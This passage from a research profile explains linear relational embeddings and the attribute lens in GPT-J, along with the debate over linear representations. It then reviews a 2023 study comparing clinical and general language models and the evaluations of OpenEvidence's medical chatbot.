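$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

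At the nearby point (1.1, 2), the formula gives (1.2, 3.1), and the true value is (1.21, 3.1). At (3, 2), it gives (5, 5), but the true value is (9, 5). The second number is right everywhere because that part of F is linear, while the error in the first grows with distance. A language model's representations of two musicians can be far apart, so if a formula derived from some musicians gives the right instrument for others, F must be fairly linear across that range.

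The researchers averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments. They also had to multiply W by a constant β, which gives the linear relational embedding (LRE) of the relation:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s)=\beta Ws+b$$

They needed β because W consistently underestimated how much o changes from one subject to another. In the four relations they measured, the actual change was 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted change. They attribute this to layer normalisation, a step that rescales representations and so hides changes in their size. For GPT-J they set β to 2.25.

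### Two tests and 47 relations

The team collected 47 relations, including factual ones such as a country's capital, linguistic ones such as an adjective's comparative form, and stereotypes such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. They kept only the examples the model answered correctly.

Their first test, faithfulness, is how often the LRE and the full model predict the same first token for a new subject. The second, causality, runs the formula backwards. To make the model write that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took o′ from a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and calculated the change in s that should turn o into o′:

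$$\Delta s=W^{\dagger}(o'-o)$$

W† is an approximate inverse of W that leaves out its weakest directions, which would otherwise add noise. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Possible objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
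| First name to gender | 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Country to currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

MIT News' *Large language models use a surprisingly simple mechanism* reported that the functions retrieved the correct information "more than 60 percent of the time". In the paper, only 48% of the relations reached that level of faithfulness. Average faithfulness over all relations was 0.59, and would have been 0.43 without β. The 60% mark is also much easier to reach for some relations than others, since a random guess between two genders is right half the time.

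Hernandez himself was more measured, telling MIT News in 2024 that "there are sometimes really simple mechanisms" inside these complicated models, but that "not everything is linearly encoded". For some facts that a model could state correctly, he and his colleagues found no linear function that reproduced its answers, which suggested to him that the model was "doing something more intricate to store that information". For example, GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but none of the linear methods they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

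The paper tentatively suggests that people and companies have too many names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. That can't be the whole reason, because the LRE for superlatives reached 0.93 with 79 possible answers, while the one for company headquarters reached only 0.21 with 163. Hernandez said he and his collaborators wanted to study the non-linear cases and larger models next.

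### The attribute lens

The researchers also used LREs to build the attribute lens, a tool for looking inside a model. It applies one relation's LRE to the representation of each word at each layer and shows the resulting answer. For the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports shows basketball and the lens for universities shows Princeton, both correct for the former senator. Hernandez argued that the model encodes this information even when it goes on to write about something else.

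In a harder test, they tried to mislead GPT-J with 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then had the model complete the same sentence. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. The attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject (England in this example), gave the true answer 54% of the time and ranked it in its top three 71% of the time. When the prompt contained the falsehood once, with an instruction to repeat it exactly, the lens gave the true answer 63% of the time.

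This shows that the truth was still recoverable from the representation when the model wrote something false. It isn't evidence of deception, since copying the sentence was a sensible response to these prompts. The lens is only as accurate as its LRE, so it would help little in checking who runs a company.

### Does the model compute it this way?

Hernandez and colleagues sometimes say that a linear function approximates the model, but elsewhere they describe a system that the model "employs". Mor Geva Pipek of Tel Aviv University, who was not involved in the work, used the weaker wording when she told MIT News that the model's non-linear computation "can be well-approximated" by a linear function. Showing that the model employs such a system takes more evidence, because a linear function can closely match a non-linear one on the inputs tested.

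The need for β is a reason to doubt that F is linear. If F were linear, its derivatives would be the same for every subject, W would predict each change exactly, and β would be 1. Layer normalisation may well explain why β is not 1, but it is part of the model's computation, so the computation is linear only after a correction.

In the causality test, the researchers calculate the edit with W†, but the model's own later layers turn the edited representation into an answer. A successful edit therefore shows that the model responds to that direction, but is much weaker evidence that its response is linear. This may be why edits to a country's currency worked 98% of the time even though the LRE matched the model's answers only 58% of the time.

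Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for Subspace Activation Patching* that a naive intervention on a subspace can also mislead, by creating the illusion of having found the feature a model uses. The LRE paper partly guards against this by comparing its calculated edits with a direct substitution, in which Cat Stevens's real representation replaced Miles Davis's. For the relations the paper examined closely, the edits worked about as well as the substitution.

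Work on individual neurons suggests a more complicated mechanism. Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the process was still interpretable. A single matrix W adds up the effects of all such paths, so it describes the relationship between input and output well but the steps between them poorly.

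Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", which means roughly that models represent concepts as directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into the claim that a model embeds features linearly and the claim that a linear function can decode them. LREs are evidence mainly for the second. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such claims are well defined only for a particular model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. The LRE paper does well by this standard in reporting its results by model, layer and relation, but the claim that language models in general "often use" linear functions does not meet it.

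Few researchers now defend the strongest version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a linear direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found features arranged in circles, and moving a representation around a circle predictably changed the model's answers to modular arithmetic problems. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but says that linear directions approximate some features well enough to be useful.

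In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), John Hewitt of Columbia University trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's representations, that steers the model towards four different tasks depending on the vector's length. If the model processed directions linearly, a longer vector would produce more of the same effect. He also trained two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third. He advises researchers to expect complex reactions to any intervention and to concentrate on strong evaluations.

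Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, so they show what can happen inside a model, but not what usually happens when it processes text about musicians or countries. A linear formula may still hold across the representations of real subjects, and he accepts that linear probes and additive steering often work well. But his results undercut any argument that a direction must keep its meaning when it is scaled or combined with another. REMEDI is less exposed to this criticism than the stronger reading of LREs, because its evidence is measured changes in the model's output. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* recommends judging all such methods by measured changes in output. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, but a vector added early also changes what every later layer adds, so the architecture does not guarantee that the vector's overall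 effect is linear.

LREs could be useful even if they aren't the model's mechanism, provided that the difference between linear and non-linear relations predicts something else about its behaviour. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests this by comparing how linear a relation is with whether a model invents an answer or declines to give one when it lacks the fact. If the two are linked, the relations that Hernandez's LREs failed to capture, such as companies' chief executives, would also be informative, because a relation's linearity score could help predict which of these a model does.

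## Clinical language models and the move to OpenEvidence

While he was studying how language models store facts, Hernandez also worked on the practical question of what kind of model a hospital should use to read its own records. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) compares small models trained on medical notes with much larger general ones. Eric Lehman, the first author, was also a PhD student at MIT. The paper measures how well the models perform and doesn't examine how they work internally.

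### A hospital's three options

Lehman and colleagues imagined a hospital that wants to automate a task such as searching a patient's old notes. The hospital could train its own model on clinical notes and then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of the task. It could fine-tune a general model trained by someone else. Or it could leave a very large model such as GPT-3 unchanged and put instructions and a few examples in the prompt, a method called in-context learning.

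Clinical notes differ from web pages and also from medical journals. Doctors write them quickly, with unexplained abbreviations and slips such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture". The researchers chose three tasks that depend on reading them:

- MedNLI: decide whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a note, contradicts it, or does neither.
- RadQA: find the answer to a doctor's question in a radiology report.
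- CLIP: find the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up, and label them by type, such as an appointment or a change of medication.

They compared 12 models with between 220 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They had trained three themselves, using the design of Google's T5 and about 1.2 billion words of notes from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. The table shows nine of the 12. The scores for MedNLI are accuracy, and the scores for the other two are F1, which penalises both missed and false answers.

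| Model | Parameters | Main training text | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | General | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.594 |
| Clinical-T5-Base | 220 million | Notes | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.652 |
| RoBERTa | 345 million | General | 0.852 | 0.684 | 0.677 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | Journals, some notes | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.707 |
| GatorTron | 345 million | Notes | 0.883 | 0.759 | 0.690 |
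| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | Notes | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | Journals | 0.870 | 0.698 | 0.666 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | General | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.640 |
| GPT-3 (prompt only) | 175 billion | Undisclosed | 0.805 | 0.619 | 0.146 |

Small clinical models easily beat GPT-3, but this is little evidence for the value of clinical training, because T5-Base, a general model about 800 times smaller than GPT-3, also beat it on all three tasks. T5-Base had been fine-tuned, unlike GPT-3. GPT-3 did worst on CLIP, partly because of the dataset's odd conventions. For example, a bare heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" counts as follow-up information if the sentence after it does, which is hard to explain in a prompt.

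Comparisons between models of the same size and design give better evidence. In these, training on clinical text raised scores by about one to eight percentage points. Clinical-T5-Large also roughly matched T5-XL, which is four times its size. More computation doesn't explain the gains, since RoBERTa was trained with more than BioClinRoBERTa or GatorTron. The best mixture of training text is less clear, because BioClinRoBERTa had the highest or tied-highest score on every measure in the table, but clinical notes made up only about 3% of its training text.

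Clinical training helped most when labelled examples were scarce. On CLIP, every fine-tuned model beat GPT-3 after training on just five labelled discharge summaries. On RadQA, GPT-3 beat the small clinical models only when those models were trained on just 49 labelled questions.

### When a small model pays for itself

A hospital that trains its own model pays at the start and saves later, because a small model is cheaper to run. Training a model with P parameters on T tokens takes about 6PT arithmetic operations, and running it on T tokens takes about 2PT. Leaving out fine-tuning and differences in how models split words, a small model and a larger ready-made one have cost the same once

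$$6P_{\text{small}}T_{\text{train}}+2P_{\text{small}}T=2P_{\text{large}}T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{3\,P_{\text{small}}\,T_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{large}}-P_{\text{small}}}$$

Clinical-T5-Large has 0.77 billion parameters and was trained on 38 billion tokens, counting many passes over the same notes. Using it instead of T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, would save enough computation to offset that training after about 39 billion tokens. Lehman and colleagues estimate about 40 billion, which is two and a half years of notes at a large health system in Florida if the model processes each note once for a single task. The estimate covers only computation, and a hospital would also have to pay people to build and maintain the model.

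The test also favoured the clinical models, because all three tasks use text from MIMIC and all the clinical models in the comparison were trained on MIMIC text. The results are therefore a weaker guide to hospitals whose doctors write differently. Li, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) noted in *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?* that researchers had still done little to evaluate the clinical T5 models or compare them with others.

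The paper won the best-paper award at the 2023 Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning (CHIL). The conference's page for the paper lists Hernandez's affiliation as "MIT and Xyla". Xyla was OpenEvidence's research group, according to OpenEvidence's notice of the award. Six of the ten authors list Xyla as an affiliation, including Daniel Nadler and Zachary Ziegler, who founded OpenEvidence. They had a commercial interest in the paper's findings. However, the team released its code and models, so anyone who obtains access to the hospital data can check the results.

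### How the finding has aged

The paper is now out of date as a guide to choosing a model, because GPT-3 is long obsolete and general models have improved much faster than medical ones. The closest thing to a repeat of the 2023 test is *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built from real clinical text, on which most medical models did worse than their general counterparts. *BRIDGE* attributes this to developers building the medical models on outdated general ones and training them mainly on journal articles instead of health records. The second reason fits the 2023 results, in which PubMedGPT, trained only on journals, did worse on all three tasks than the much smaller BioClinRoBERTa.

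In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and the best medical model 25.6%. The earlier paper's claim about model size has held up better. On the same benchmark, the medical model MedGemma 27B roughly matched Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash, though both scored only about 6%. In *From Small to Large* (November 2026), MedGemma 27B beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, on medical questions. Medical training still helps a small model, but a hospital that can use the best general model has less reason to choose a small medical one.

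### What OpenEvidence makes

OpenEvidence makes a search engine and chatbot for doctors. A doctor might ask about the first-line treatment for pneumonia, and the system writes an answer with links to the research behind it. It can also draft letters to insurers and notes of patient visits. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Nadler and Ziegler founded the company in 2021, and by 2025 the product drew on 35 million publications. The product is free for verified health professionals in the United States, and the company earns money from advertising.

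OpenEvidence says that more than 40% of American physicians use it on an average day and that it supported about 18 million consultations in December 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *JPM26*). The company also says that investors valued it at $3.5 billion in July 2025 (OpenEvidence, 2025).

Nadler has attributed the product to his team's insight about training smaller, specialised models on peer-reviewed literature, according to *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, a podcast page from Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. The 2023 paper makes a similar argument, but its clearest gains came from training on notes, for tasks that involve reading notes. Different kinds of medical text help with different tasks. GatorTron, trained mostly on notes, was better than PubMedGPT at reading records but scored ten points lower on the US medical licensing exam.

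OpenEvidence also relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant documents and then writes an answer from them. Lehman led the machine-learning work on this, according to his CV. Developers can specialise such a product by choosing which documents it searches and how it searches them, whatever text its language model was trained on.

### OpenEvidence against general models

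Independent tests of the product have produced conflicting results. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a rival clinical tool, with three general-purpose models. It used 500 exam-style questions from the MedQA dataset and 500 prompts from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by physicians. The table gives the percentages.

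| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 75.2 |

On the exam questions, the difference between OpenEvidence and Claude was small enough to be due to chance, although OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam. The gap on HealthBench was much larger, and the clinical tools lost the most points on completeness, communication and attention to context. But OpenAI created HealthBench and its GPT-4.1 model did the grading, so the set-up may have suited GPT-5, though it is less obvious why it would have suited Gemini and Claude.

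*Nature Medicine* published a later version in June 2026 with newer general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The general models again outperformed the clinical tools, this time also on questions physicians had asked in practice. However, the MedQA scores for OpenEvidence and UpToDate in eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* are identical to those from 2025, which suggests that the researchers updated the general models but reused the clinical tools' old answers. One referee wrote that the first version had "fundamental flaws" but conceded that its basic observation might be right, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026).

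*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) reached the opposite result. The researchers started with 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. For each case, physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers then checked which of these actions each system recommended. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test, accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

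Four clinical tools that search medical sources had the lowest error rates and, as a group, beat the four best general models. Wu and colleagues report the four tools' results together, so the study supports clinical search tools in general, not OpenEvidence in particular. A press release from OpenEvidence (2026) promotes a different finding from the study, that physicians who were free to use any resource chose its product more often than all other outside chatbots combined, but this shows popularity rather than accuracy.

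Clinical tools did badly on completeness in one study but made the fewest errors in another, where most serious errors were omissions. The way the researchers accessed the tools may partly explain this discrepancy. Vishwanath and colleagues typed questions into the clinical tools' websites, while Wu and colleagues mainly used direct software connections. When Wu and colleagues also tested products by hand, the scores were lower than through direct connections in every case they could compare, although they ran the two kinds of test at slightly different times.

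Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared OpenEvidence with three other AI systems in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They showed 149 physicians pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked on OpenEvidence, matching the questions to each physician's specialty. They scored accuracy by subtracting the percentage of comparisons each system lost from the percentage it won. OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on questions from HealthBench, with +14.1.

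None of the authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 of them, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. The main questions also came from OpenEvidence's own users, who may choose it for the kinds of questions it answers well. These are good reasons to discount the size of its lead, but they don't fully explain it, because OpenEvidence also led among physicians who had never used it and on questions from other sources.

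None of these studies tests the 2023 claim about training. A better search system, a better library or more careful instructions could each produce the clinical tools' advantage. To isolate the effect of medical training, researchers would have to give a general model and a medically trained version of it the same documents and instructions.

It is also unclear how much patients benefit from better answers. In a randomised trial with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans, but the physicians often left out good suggestions and still did worse than many AI systems alone. Simon Spichak, who covered the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, found little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

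### What is known of Hernandez's role

Hernandez was affiliated with OpenEvidence's research group by the 2023 conference, about a year before he finished his PhD. The company's team page, dated 2025, lists his MIT doctorate and his work with Andreas but gives no job title or start date. Among his colleagues there, Jonas Wulff, a co-author of the clinical paper, had been a postdoctoral researcher with Torralba, and Lehman came from another MIT group.

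Contrary Research calls Hernandez OpenEvidence's Chief Scientist and writes that the company recruited him and Lehman in 2021. The date is doubtful, since Lehman's website lists his start date as July 1, 2022, and his CV lists June 2022. The title is more believable, because Contrary Research's title for Lehman, Head of Clinical NLP (natural language processing), matches the one on his website. But the report of Hernandez's title is still secondhand, and the latest evidence that he works at OpenEvidence dates from 2025.

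His documented link to Transluce is his earlier work with its co-founder, Schwettmann, which is not evidence that he has held a position there.
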